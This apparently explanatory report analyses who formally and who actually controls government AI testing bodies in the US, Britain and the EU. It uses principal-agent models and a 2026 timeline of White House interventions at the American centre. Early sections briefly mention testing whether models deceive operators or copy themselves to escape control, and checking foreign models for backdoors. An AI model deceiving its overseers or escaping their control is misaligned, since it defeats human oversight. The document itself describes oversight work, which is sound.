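# Formal and Actual Control of Government AI Evaluation and Security Bodies

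## What it means to supervise an AI evaluation body

An AI evaluation body is a government organisation that tests AI models, or other information technology, for capability, safety or security. A ministry or agency is formally responsible for each one. The American body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026). If they do so, Commerce still officially supervises the centre, but someone else may decide what it does.

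### What evaluation bodies do

The British government says it set up the first state organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) lists the institute's three jobs as testing advanced models, doing basic research on making them safer, and sharing its findings with ministers, regulators, companies and other countries. Its tests were meant to show whether a model would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a weapon, how well its safeguards withstood deliberate attack, what harm it might do to users and society, and whether it could escape its operators' control, for instance by deceiving them or copying itself. The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

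Testing before release depends on the developer's consent. The company gives the institute's staff access to an unreleased model, the staff look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and the company decides what to do about what they find. The findings can be specific. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the documents OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published about Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found.

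The American centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. On its page of the same name, NIST tells the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also examines models from rival countries for hidden backdoors, helps industry write voluntary standards, and represents American interests against foreign rules that Washington considers burdensome. It can do some of its testing without any company's permission. In 2026, for example, it assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released with open weights, meaning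 that anyone could download and run the model.

Neither body can force a company to do anything. The British government wrote in 2023 that its institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as safe and would bear no responsibility for decisions to release one. The American centre works through voluntary agreements, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Both governments created these bodies to inform other people's decisions.

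The European Union is the main exception. The European Commission's *European AI Office* describes an office that can evaluate general-purpose models, demand information from their makers and apply sanctions, using powers that the EU's AI Act gives the Commission. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information late that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and a warning of possible fines. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model.

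### Formal control, actual control and independence

Formal control is the legal or official right to direct a body, appoint its head, fund it and answer for it. The supervising ministry is the ministry, department or regulator that the law or the official organisation chart names as responsible. Actual control is the ability to determine what the body does, even when the supervising ministry would prefer otherwise. The controlling authority is the one whose instructions the body follows when instructions conflict. It may well be the supervising ministry, and nobody may have reason to ask until a conflict arises.

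In law, a direction is a binding instruction from a minister or other superior to a public body, and some laws require the minister to write it down and publish it. Economists and political scientists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. An evaluation body is an agent, and often more than one party tries to act as its principal.

Suppose a testing institute discovers that an unreleased model can break into the software that runs power stations. The industry ministry, which supervises the institute, wants a public warning within a week so that the operators can protect themselves. The prime minister's office wants silence until after a trade summit. Whichever office the institute obeys controls it, at least over publication, regardless of which one formally supervises it. If both offices had wanted the warning published, an outsider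 could not have told from its publication which of them was in charge.

An AI evaluation body may also have nobody in charge of it. The ministry has no one who understands the tests, the prime minister's office has lost interest, and the staff decide for themselves what to examine and when to publish. A body is independent only when it is free from direction by any authority on defined matters, such as test findings. For example, a statute might forbid anyone outside the institute to alter or delay its findings while leaving the ministry free to set its budget and choose which models it tests. That institute would be independent in its findings and under the ministry's control in everything else. A neglected body can look independent, but its staff have no such protection and could be given orders at any time.

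People often use "independent" more loosely. The Associated Press called CAISI "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but NIST's description of the centre mentions no rule that shields any of its work from instructions. Independence is also different from lawful supervision, since a body can take orders only from its lawful supervisor and still not be free to report what it finds.

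### The six means of control

An authority controls an evaluation body through six kinds of decisions. For each kind, one can ask what the supervising ministry would be doing if it actually had control.

- Appointment and dismissal. The ministry would choose the head and could remove that person without another office's consent. When the American centre's director resigned in July 2026, NIST's own director became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, which is what the organisation chart would lead one to expect. In Britain it was likewise the supervising department that announced a new vice-chair for the institute that September, in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).
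- Money. The ministry would set the budget within whatever the legislature allows, and could refuse funds for work it opposed. Its control weakens if the body can go to another sponsor for the difference.
- Choice of tasks. The ministry would approve the programme of work and could add a test or strike one out. Commerce used this power in 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre a new name and a list of duties, though the department added that the secretary was acting under the direction of President Trump.
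- Assignment of staff. The ministry would decide where officials work and to whom they report, and another office that wanted to borrow them would have to ask. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.
- Access to information. The ministry would see the full results, secret ones included, as early as anyone outside the body, and would decide who else received them. A ministry that gets only a summary can't judge whether the testers did their work properly. NIST gives its centre the lead only in unclassified evaluations, so on classified ones Commerce may have to rely on what other agencies choose to share.
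- Permission to publish. The ministry would give the final approval, and no other office could block a report that it had cleared. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June 2026 that administration officials, among them the National Cyber Director, had told the American centre to halt its public assessments of models. The halt did not cover everything, since NIST has listed a guide to handling incidents during training and evaluation that carries the centre's new name.

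Different authorities can hold different means of control. A commerce ministry may pay the evaluation body's salaries while a security agency decides what it may publish, so who controls the body depends on the kind of decision. Permission to publish and the choice of tasks probably deserve the most attention, because they directly affect what anyone learns about a model. Funding and appointments influence the body more slowly, through what staff expect will happen to them if they displease someone.

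A published list of duties is weak evidence of who supervises an evaluation body, because it can read much the same whoever gives the orders. The list on NIST's site in November 2026 repeats the Commerce Department's 2025 list almost word for word. The main change is that "SI", for the president's preferred term "super intelligence", replaces "AI". Yet the reported order to stop publishing assessments and the reported request to answer to the White House both came between the two versions.

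### Where the bodies officially sit

The table gives the official position of three bodies in 2026. Older descriptions of the British institute name the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which supervised it until the prime minister broke up the department in July (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026).

| Evaluation body | Official place in government | Power over companies | Size |
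|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | Part of NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department | None; works by voluntary agreement | $10 million a year |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Part of the Cabinet Office | None; companies give access voluntarily | £66 million a year |
| European Union: AI Office | Part of the European Commission, within its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | Binding requests for information, model evaluations, sanctions | More than 125 staff |

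The British entry follows the AI Security Institute's page on the government website, and the budget comes from the institute's own site. The European Commission (2024) made the EU's AI Office part of the directorate-general's administrative structure and subject to its annual management plan. Although the office has legal powers, it is therefore not a separate agency, and the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) also lists it as a Commission body. The office's staff figure covers much besides testing, because only one of its six units is named for AI safety, and others promote innovation, robotics and uses of AI in health.

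France and Japan involved several authorities from the start. France launched its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, with the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprises steering it jointly. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry, with other ministries taking part. Given the changes in London and Washington, these founding arrangements may no longer hold in full.

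### Why control matters

Testers can miss a dangerous ability, or they can raise an alarm over a harmless model and delay its maker by months. The minister who heads the supervising ministry officially answers to the legislature for either mistake. But a minister who could neither order the test nor stop it can do little more than apologise, and the person who did give the orders may never have to explain them. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing reports on particular models. The reported order had come at least partly from the National Cyber Director, who does not work for the Commerce Department.

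Who controls an evaluation body also affects what it tests for. Britain's 2023 plan included psychological harm, discrimination and damage to democracy among the subjects for testing. The American list of 2025 omits all three and adds the state of international competition. Both choices are defensible, but a model's discrimination will go undetected if the programme never tests for it. A trade ministry, a security agency and a head of government's office would each choose different subjects and differ on how much to publish. Critics of the reported White House arrangement told the Associated Press they worried that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry.

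The case for the White House, also reported by the Associated Press, is that a centre closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. The American centre is short of both. Its budget is about an eighth of the British institute's by the Associated Press's figures, or a little over a sixth by Transformer's. Transformer also judged that the British institute had more influence across its government, though neither body has regulatory powers, and noted its staff's close links to the prime minister's office and the intelligence services. So an evaluation body may gain influence by moving closer to the centre of power. Whether it can still deliver unwelcome results there depends on what protects its findings.

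Companies, allies and the public all have to decide how far to rely on an evaluation body's findings. A developer that voluntarily shares an unreleased model can stop if it suspects that the results will go to an office with other purposes, such as delaying the model's release. Britain and the United States have agreed to share research and model testing, and each needs to know who can edit or withhold what the other sends. American regulators publish their crash-test data, so car buyers can compare one car with another. The public is in the weakest position to judge tests of an unreleased AI model, because it has neither the model nor the test records and sees only the results that the company and whoever controls publication allow to be released.

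## Why legal authority and real control come apart

A minister can have full legal authority over an evaluation body and still approve whatever its staff propose, because the staff understand the tests and the minister does not. If another office can help or hurt the staff more than the minister can, they also have reason to follow its instructions first. Economists and political scientists have modelled both situations, mostly for companies and legislatures. Their models don't show who controls a particular testing institute, but they do show what would have to change for control to pass from one authority to another.

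### Knowledge and the right to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. These correspond to formal and actual control. Aghion and Tirole take the underlying observation from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that officials can exert substantial control over the machinery of government without owning any of it. Similarly, in companies, shareholders have limited control over the board of directors, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever the company's divisions send them.

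The model has one superior and one subordinate, who must choose one project or none. Suppose a ministry and its testing institute are choosing next year's programme of tests. At first, every candidate programme looks the same to both of them, and some would turn out so badly that neither would want to pick one without knowing more.

1. The ministry and the institute each investigate the candidates, at some cost to themselves. The ministry learns everything about them with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The institute learns everything with probability e.
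2. If the institute is informed, it recommends the programme that its staff like best. If not, it admits as much and recommends nothing.
3. If the ministry is informed, it picks its own favourite, whatever the institute recommended. If it is uninformed, it approves the recommendation, because it expects to gain something from the institute's choice and could do much worse by guessing.

The institute therefore decides whenever it is informed and the ministry isn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. If the ministry is informed with probability E = 0.2 and the institute with probability e = 0.8, the ministry decides in 20% of cases and the institute in 64% (0.8 × 0.8). In the remaining 16% (0.8 × 0.2), neither is informed and no programme goes ahead. In 100 such decisions, the ministry would on average approve 84 programmes but choose only 20 of them itself.

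Each side's payoff is what it expects to gain from the programme, less the cost of its own investigation:

Ministry: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gP(E)

Institute: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gA(e)

Here B is the ministry's gain from its favourite programme and b is the staff's gain from theirs. Staff might prefer a programme because it would teach them something, build their reputations or be easier to carry out. The costs of investigation, gP and gA, rise ever more steeply as each side tries to increase its chance of success.

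Aghion and Tirole use two congruence parameters, α and β, to measure how far the two sides want the same thing. Both are greater than zero and at most one. When the institute gets its favourite programme, the ministry can expect a fraction α of B. When the ministry gets its favourite, the staff can expect a fraction β of b. If α = 1, the ministry loses nothing by letting the institute choose. If α = 0.1, the ministry can expect only a tenth of B, but an uninformed ministry still approves the programme because a tenth is better than nothing.

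Even an uninformed superior can get some use from the legal right to decide. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can verify at once, from soft information, which it must take on trust. If the institute has hard evidence about which programmes would harm the ministry, the ministry can refuse to approve anything until it sees that evidence. It can then rule out the worst programmes, though it still won't know which one it would like best. An institute that keeps test records a non-specialist can check is easier to supervise in this way than one that relies on its experts' impressions.

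### What closer supervision costs

The obvious remedy for an ignorant ministry is to make it less ignorant. In this model that does increase the ministry's control, but it also gives the institute less reason to find anything out. Each side investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it is worth:

Ministry: (1 − αe)B = marginal cost of its effort

Institute: (1 − E)b = marginal cost of its effort

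According to its equation, the ministry investigates harder when it has more at stake, when it expects to disagree with the institute, and when the institute is unlikely to have learned much. The institute's equation has 1 − E on the left because the institute's work affects the outcome only if the ministry is uninformed. As E rises, the staff expect the ministry to overrule them more often, so they put in less effort.

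Suppose the staff's costs rise so that e always equals 1 − E. This is an invented simplification, chosen because it reproduces the numbers above. If the ministry then hires specialists and raises E from 0.2 to 0.5, e falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The table sets B at 100 and leaves out what the ministry spends on its own investigation.

| | E = 0.2, e = 0.8 | E = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry decides | 20% | 50% |
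| Institute decides | 64% | 25% |
| Nobody decides | 16% | 25% |
| Ministry's expected gain if α = 0.5 | 52 | 62.5 |
| Ministry's expected gain if α = 0.9 | 77.6 | 72.5 |

The ministry's control more than doubles. If the ministry and the institute often want different things (α = 0.5), the ministry gains from hiring the specialists, provided they cost less than 10.5. If the two mostly agree (α = 0.9), the ministry is worse off even if the specialists work for free, because the institute has stopped investigating things the ministry would have been glad to know. A ministry that trusts its testers may therefore be wise to leave most decisions to them. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-designed organisation always gives superiors more to supervise than they can handle, because this makes their promise not to interfere believable.

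How far this applies to AI testing depends on the task. Aghion and Tirole's model is about work in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand, such as deciding which unexamined ability of a new AI system deserves attention. Where everyone knows what misconduct looks like, they accept the ordinary view that closer monitoring makes people behave better. A ministry can probably check whether testers have leaked a company's secrets without reducing their initiative, but it risks doing so if it second-guesses what they choose to investigate.

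The testers may also hold back information that would help the ministry investigate for itself. In the model, they volunteer it only if β is greater than e. If e is 0.8, they share it only when they expect the ministry's choice to give them more than four-fifths of the benefit they would get from their own preferred choice. A ministry that its testers distrust is therefore likely to stay uninformed, which leaves more decisions to the testers. If the ministry gave them the legal right to decide, they would no longer have this reason for secrecy, because the ministry couldn't use the information to overrule them. The testers would also investigate more, and the ministry less. Aghion and Tirole warn that complete openness under delegation probably wouldn't hold in a more realistic version of the model. Still, a ministry could be better informed if its testers had the final word on their findings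 than if it had the right to rewrite them.

### A second superior

The ministry is the only superior in the model, so any control it loses goes to its subordinate, the institute. A prime minister's office can take control from the ministry only if the institute has some reason to obey that office. Economists call it common agency when several principals try to influence the same agent.

*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) distinguishes two ways that several parties can come to share an agent. In delegated common agency, the parties choose to hand certain decisions to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has a decision to make that affects several parties, and each of them tries to influence it. The paper places most public administration in the second category, and gives the example of a firm that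 has to deal with several levels of government or several agencies at once, each with its own aims. An institute that two authorities set up together, as France's was, looks more like delegated common agency, while a ministry's institute that starts getting calls from the head of government's office looks more like the intrinsic kind.

In their model, the principals can't see what the agent does, but they can all see the result. Each principal independently announces how it will reward or punish each possible result, and the agent responds to the sum of these offers. Suppose publishing a report would earn a director a ministry's approval, worth 10, and the displeasure of the prime minister's office, worth −15. Publishing would then leave the director 5 worse off, whichever of the two has the legal right to give the order.

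The principals jointly get the agent's chosen action at the lowest possible cost, because each can cancel out the others' offers and replace them with its own, but that action may be the wrong one. Bernheim and Whinston show that when hidden information keeps even united principals from the ideal result, rival principals generally do worse still. An evaluation body has a lot of hidden information, so two authorities that compete to direct it will probably get worse results than if they agreed on instructions.

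### What it costs to disobey

A director with two superiors might choose which one to obey by comparing the expected loss from ignoring each. That loss is the chance that the superior notices, times the chance that it then punishes the director, times how much the director would lose. The following numbers are invented.

In the earlier example of the power-station warning, the supervising ministry wants to publish the warning and the prime minister's office wants to hold it back. Losses run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the end of the director's career.

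- If the director stays silent, the ministry is almost certain to notice (0.9). It has rarely punished anyone (0.1), and the worst it would do is cut next year's budget (40). The expected cost is 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6.
- If the director publishes quietly on the institute's website, the prime minister's office may miss it at first (0.6). If it does notice, it is as likely as not to retaliate (0.5), probably by blocking the director's next appointment (60). The expected cost is 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 = 18.

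The director stays silent because the prime minister's office is much more likely than the ministry to act on what it sees, even though the ministry has the legal authority and watches the institute more closely. The prime minister's office may never have to issue a threat, since the director can work this out.

Now suppose a new law lets only the minister block a promotion and requires the minister to give written reasons. The prime minister's office might still find a way to retaliate, but the chance falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the expected loss from publishing falls to 1.8. That is less than 3.6, so the director publishes. The ministry has regained control without any new power to punish, because the prime minister's office can no longer retaliate as easily.

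An office can become the controlling authority by improving any of the three numbers. It can place an informant inside the institute, punish one disobedient official as a warning to others, or gain influence over something the staff care about more than their budget. The threat of embarrassment is easy to overlook. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, cites earlier research in which American administrators took great care to avoid being humiliated by congressional committees, partly because such humiliation made their own staff harder to manage.

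### When several overseers watch less than one would

Gailmard's model suggests that a body with two superiors may not be scrutinized more closely than a body with one, even when the superiors want exactly the same thing. In the model, an agency knows how difficult a project is, but its two overseers don't. Either overseer can pay for an audit that may reveal the truth. Both soon learn the results, so each would rather the other paid. Gailmard has legislative committees in mind, but the reasoning should also apply to ministries.

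Suppose an audit would reveal everything, cost 8 and be worth 6 to each of two ministries. Together they would gain 12, but neither will pay 8 to gain 6, so there is no audit. If one ministry could also earn favourable publicity worth 3, its gain would rise to 9 and it would pay for the audit. Legislators who investigate waste to get publicity benefit their colleagues in the same way.

Making the overseers care more doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the results became worth 7 to each ministry, they would now order an audit costing 6.5, but not one costing 13, even though its results would be worth 14 to them jointly. The range of prices at which they fail to order a worthwhile audit would widen from 6–12 to 7–14. Gailmard finds that more reliable audits also widen this range, and can even leave the overseers worse off in total, because once one audit is fairly likely to succeed, the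 second overseer no longer orders its own.

Uninformed overseers also get less effort from the agency. An agency can exaggerate the difficulty of its work to earn easy rewards, so each overseer limits the rewards it offers for effort. Neither considers how its own caution harms the other. With two overseers, this loss of effort occurs twice, and it disappears if an audit reveals to both how difficult the work is. Gailmard adds that the amount of auditing can also be exactly right, depending on its cost.

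Spy agencies are a close comparison for AI testing because secrecy makes both hard to oversee. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that adding overseers after each intelligence scandal has weakened American oversight. The overseers neglect their duties, and the agencies "forum shop", taking a question to whichever overseer will give the answer they want. As a result, the agencies end up setting policy themselves.

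Aghion and Tirole suggest that a subordinate's influence under several superiors depends on how those superiors make decisions. If each has a veto, disagreement among them makes it more likely that one will block the subordinate's proposal. Under looser, collegial arrangements, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other. An institute that needs consent from both a ministry and a security agency to publish will often publish nothing, but if consent from either is enough, it can choose which to ask.

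### How a gap begins

A gap between formal and actual control can arise without anyone planning it. Governments sometimes create a testing body in a hurry, after an alarming demonstration or before an international summit. Writing a law for a new agency takes too long, so they put the body inside an existing ministry that already has a payroll, lawyers and a building. The ministry becomes responsible for something that other people designed. Haste also affects later decisions. Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the less time a superior will spend investigating before approving a subordinate's proposal, and that a superior who trusts the subordinate enough won't investigate at all.

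New bodies often borrow their first staff from other departments. An official on a one-year loan from a security agency will return to that agency, which will decide their next post. The official therefore has much more to lose by displeasing the agency than by displeasing the body's own ministry. Control can also shift when another office takes away a body's senior officials, as the White House reportedly planned to do with three from the American centre. A ministry that loses these officials loses the people best able to tell it what the body is doing.

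A ministry without technical expertise starts with a low E, and raising it is expensive because the people the ministry needs can earn more at AI companies. The ministry also has trouble noticing disobedience. A trade official can see that a report is late but probably can't tell that the testers have dropped the most revealing test. If a security agency has people who can read the results, it may become the only informed superior, and the ministry will then find its advice hard to refuse.

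The head of government may take a personal interest in an institute. Ministers usually owe their jobs to that person, so a prime minister's office can influence the institute through the minister or by bypassing the minister. The interest can fade after a change of leader or when another crisis comes along. Control might then return to the ministry without any change in the law, or nobody might take control if the ministry has meanwhile let its expertise lapse.

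Finally, a supervisor may give up control willingly. *Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) recounts earlier research in which some ministries had very little interest in the agencies they were supposed to supervise, a condition known as "forum drift". A ministry that never asked for a testing institute may be glad when another office takes charge of it. Aghion and Tirole describe a better motive, in which a superior who could overrule subordinates on small matters refrains, to earn a reputation for intervening only when it is important. Such a superior knows enough to disagree but chooses not to, whereas an uninformed one approves because it can't judge the proposal.

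### Ceding, losing and never having control

A ministry may have ceded control of a body, lost it or never had it, and the organisation chart can be the same in all three cases. It cedes control when it could still decide but lets someone else do so. It loses control when it used to determine what the body did but its objections no longer make any difference. It never had control if another authority chose the head, the staff and the tasks from the beginning, and the ministry only paid the bills.

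One way to separate legal authority from real control is to ask whether the ministry could reverse a decision tomorrow, and how much harm that would do to it. Aghion and Tirole discuss superiors who let a subordinate go ahead but keep a right to intervene that is difficult to use, much as a legislature leaves decisions to a president whom it could impeach. Suppose that stopping a programme of tests halfway would do a ministry 30 units of harm. The ministry will tolerate a programme that is 20 units worse than the one it wanted, but stop one that is 50 units worse. Even if it didn't intervene for years, it would have given up control only over smaller matters. If it tried to stop a disastrous programme and the institute carried on, the ministry would have lost control or never had it.

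The remedies also differ. A ministry that has ceded control mainly needs to decide to take it back, although the longer it waits, the fewer people it may have who know how to use it. One that has lost control must recover the means of exercising it, such as the right to appoint the head or to see full results. A ministry that never had control must build the means of control from nothing, probably against the wishes of the authority that has always been in charge. Lawmakers will achieve little in any of these cases by restating that the ministry is responsible, because it already was.

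### Conflicting demands and useful overlap

Having several superiors can damage a body's work even if no one of them wins control. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, gave this condition the name "multiple accountabilities disorder". He pointed out that people who want an organisation to be accountable may mean any of five things:

- transparency, or openness about what it has done
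- liability, or facing consequences for it
- controllability, or carrying out its superior's wishes
- responsibility, or following laws and rules
- responsiveness, or meeting the needs and demands of the people it serves

An organisation that tries to satisfy several of these at once may do its actual job badly. Koppell studied the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the system of internet addresses. ICANN drew heavy criticism in its first four years, and its leaders struggled with conflicting ideas about what they owed and to whom. According to Schillemans and colleagues, Koppell identified the danger that leaders try to please every audience and settle on a diluted compromise that satisfies none of them.

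An AI testing institute could find itself in the same position. PA Times' *Seeking Accountability in a M.A.D. World* gives the example of responsiveness, which requires speed, and transparency, which requires thoroughness. A minister deciding on Friday whether to warn hospitals about a model wants an answer by Thursday. A legislative committee will later want every test documented and every uncertainty explained. An institute that tries to satisfy both may give the minister a hasty report and the committee incomplete records.

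Answering to more than one superior may also have benefits. Schillemans and colleagues cite several studies in which conflicting expectations made officials think more carefully and consider more factors. A second superior can also notice problems the first would rather ignore. For example, if a trade ministry asked its testers to play down a flaw in a national company's model, a security agency with its own copy of the results could object.

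Their 2017 survey went to the heads of 1,096 government agencies in Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Britain, and 496 completed it. Nearly all said that they answered to many parties, with the parent ministry the most important, but only about half thought that those parties wanted conflicting things. Larger agencies and regulators reported more conflict. Where there was conflict, ministries sent more senior people to meetings, sometimes the minister.

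Having many superiors is normal and needn't cause trouble. The survey also suggests that a ministry may respond to rival demands by paying closer attention instead of giving way. But it recorded what agency heads believed, and it can't establish whether conflict led ministers to get involved or their involvement caused the conflict. The seven countries surveyed don't include the United States or China, where power is divided differently between ministries and the political leadership.

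Optimists and pessimists about overlapping oversight may be describing different conditions. Gailmard's overseers agree, so each leaves the checking to the other. Aghion and Tirole note that overseers who disagree have more reason to find things out for themselves, because they can't rely on each other's recommendations. Overlap is therefore most likely to work as a check when the overseers have different interests, each can see the full results, and none can block publication alone. Two like-minded overseers who receive the same summary will add little to each other's supervision. If rival overseers each have a veto, they may stop the institute from reporting anything.

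### What the models leave out

In these models, the law does little more than determine who may decide. Real laws can also forbid certain orders, require that an order be in writing, or allow a court to reinstate an official whom a minister wrongly dismissed. The director's calculation captures some of this, since a dismissal that a court will reverse is a smaller loss. Aghion and Tirole remark in passing that contracts or the law should protect employees from having to carry out offensive orders, such as covering up a scandal.

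Professional norms are harder to fit into a calculation of personal gains and losses. A scientist might publish a finding because concealing it would be dishonest, and might resign if told to falsify it. One could assign a number to the loss of self-respect, but some people don't weigh self-respect against a promotion. If everyone in a field refuses to alter results, a superior can't control what the results are but may still control whether the public sees them.

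The models also treat an evaluation body as a single person. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, warn that this hides conflicts inside an agency. A director may follow the prime minister's office while a head of testing, whose career lies in the ministry, keeps sending the ministry full results. No single person or office would then control the institute, even for one kind of decision.

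Bernheim and Whinston also leave out informal influence. They assume that each principal has a recognised power to set rewards and penalties, and they set aside cases in which an outsider has to bargain with the agent. A presidential adviser with no legal power over a testing centre may be such an outsider. The adviser can offer access to the president or hint that the centre's budget is at risk, but the director has to guess whether the adviser can follow through. Much of the adviser's control then depends on how much influence the director believes the adviser has with the president, and that belief does not appear in the law or the budget.

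Theorists also disagree about who is likely to win such contests. Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2013), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, found competing predictions even on the much-studied question of whether the American president or Congress has more influence over federal agencies, so they surveyed federal executives. AI evaluation bodies are newer and smaller than most of those agencies, and nobody has yet studied them that way.

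## Control through appointments, staff and orders: the American testing centre

Between April and November 2026, White House officials reportedly removed the American centre's director, halted its public assessments of AI models and planned to take three of its senior staff. The centre remained under the Commerce Department throughout. Anonymous officials are the only source for several of these steps.

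### A centre without a statute

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute under a new name in June 2025. Transformer notes that no law sets out the body's duties. A secretary who can create a unit by announcement can usually change its duties or close it the same way.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and by October the centre had a new name to match. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the order covered communications and "non-statutory documents", so a name set by Congress would probably not have changed.

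Other agencies worked with the centre despite its lack of a statute. It leads a taskforce on the national security risks of AI, which began with officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The centre was gaining these partners at about the time White House officials began to intervene in its affairs.

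| Date | Step | Means of control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Lutnick renames the centre and lists its duties | Choice of tasks | Official announcement |
| April 2026 | White House removes the director after four days | Appointment and dismissal | Press accounts; reason unattributed |
| About April 2026 | Lutnick invites two White House officials to co-manage the centre | Possibly all six | One unnamed Commerce official |
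| May 2026 | Commerce deletes web text about testing agreements | Permission to publish | Press account; no official explanation |
| June 2026 | Administration officials halt public model assessments | Permission to publish | Unnamed sources |
| July 2026 | The next director resigns and NIST's director takes over temporarily | Appointment and dismissal | Press accounts |
| October 2026 | White House plans to move three senior officials | Assignment of staff | One unnamed White House official |
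| November 2026 | Staff receive a request to report informally to a White House office | Access to information, perhaps choice of tasks | Two unnamed former officials |

### A director removed after four days

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer, which says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. That explanation is plausible, but no official has publicly confirmed it. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

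Four days is too short to judge a director's work, so the objection was probably to Burns himself or to his former employer. Lutnick's view isn't public. If he agreed that Burns was a poor choice, he and the White House wanted the same thing. If the White House acted against Commerce's wishes, Commerce had lost control over the appointment. Either way, the White House had shown that it could veto a director, which is a narrower power than choosing one.

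The removal also gave later directors a reason to be careful. In the earlier calculation, a director had to guess how likely the prime minister's office was to retaliate for disobedience. After April, anyone running the American centre had a recent example to go by. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, served until July, and in November the centre still had no permanent head.

Fall's departure formally brought the centre closer to Commerce, because NIST's director began running it directly. But an acting head who also runs NIST has less time to learn what the testers are doing. A temporary head is also in a weak position to refuse a request from the White House, since someone else may soon have the job.

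### Shared management by invitation

In October, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that six months earlier Lutnick had asked two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage the centre. Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross was then the National Cyber Director. The claim comes from one unnamed senior Commerce official.

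If the official was right, Commerce gave up some control before anyone took it. The official also had a motive to say so, because an invitation reflects better on the secretary than a takeover. It is unclear whether the invitation came before the White House removed Burns, since six months before 12 October was mid-April, and the removal was that same month. If Lutnick issued the invitation first, Kratsios and Cairncross may have had a say in Burns's removal as co-managers. If he issued it afterwards, he may only have been accepting a loss of control that had already happened.

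"Co-manage" could mean, for example, that Kratsios and Cairncross attended a weekly meeting and gave advice, or that the director needed their consent to hire anyone, begin a test or publish a report. Attending meetings would give them information, but a consent requirement would give each of them a veto, and the centre would then have three superiors who could each block its work.

In early May the centre announced agreements to test some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. According to Fortune (2026), it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Later that month Commerce removed the section of its website describing the three agreements, without explaining why. This is weak evidence of White House control, because Commerce, which supervises the centre, was entitled to edit its own website, and the agreements may have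 continued unchanged. The removal does show how quickly the public can lose access to information about work that no law requires the government to describe.

### The halt in publication

According to the Brennan Center, the reported order to stop publishing model assessments came a week after Trump signed an executive order making the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly responsible for classified tests of advanced models. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, described the halt as a pause while the government carried out the executive order. The centre would continue to test models and share results with other agencies. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

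Cairncross, one of the officials who gave the instruction, had a stake in the policy. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* says that his office reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, and that agencies had to consult it at nearly every step. The halt may have been an attempt to keep public reports from revealing dangerous abilities before the new system was ready, but it also benefited his office at the expense of the centre, which had been doing similar work in public.

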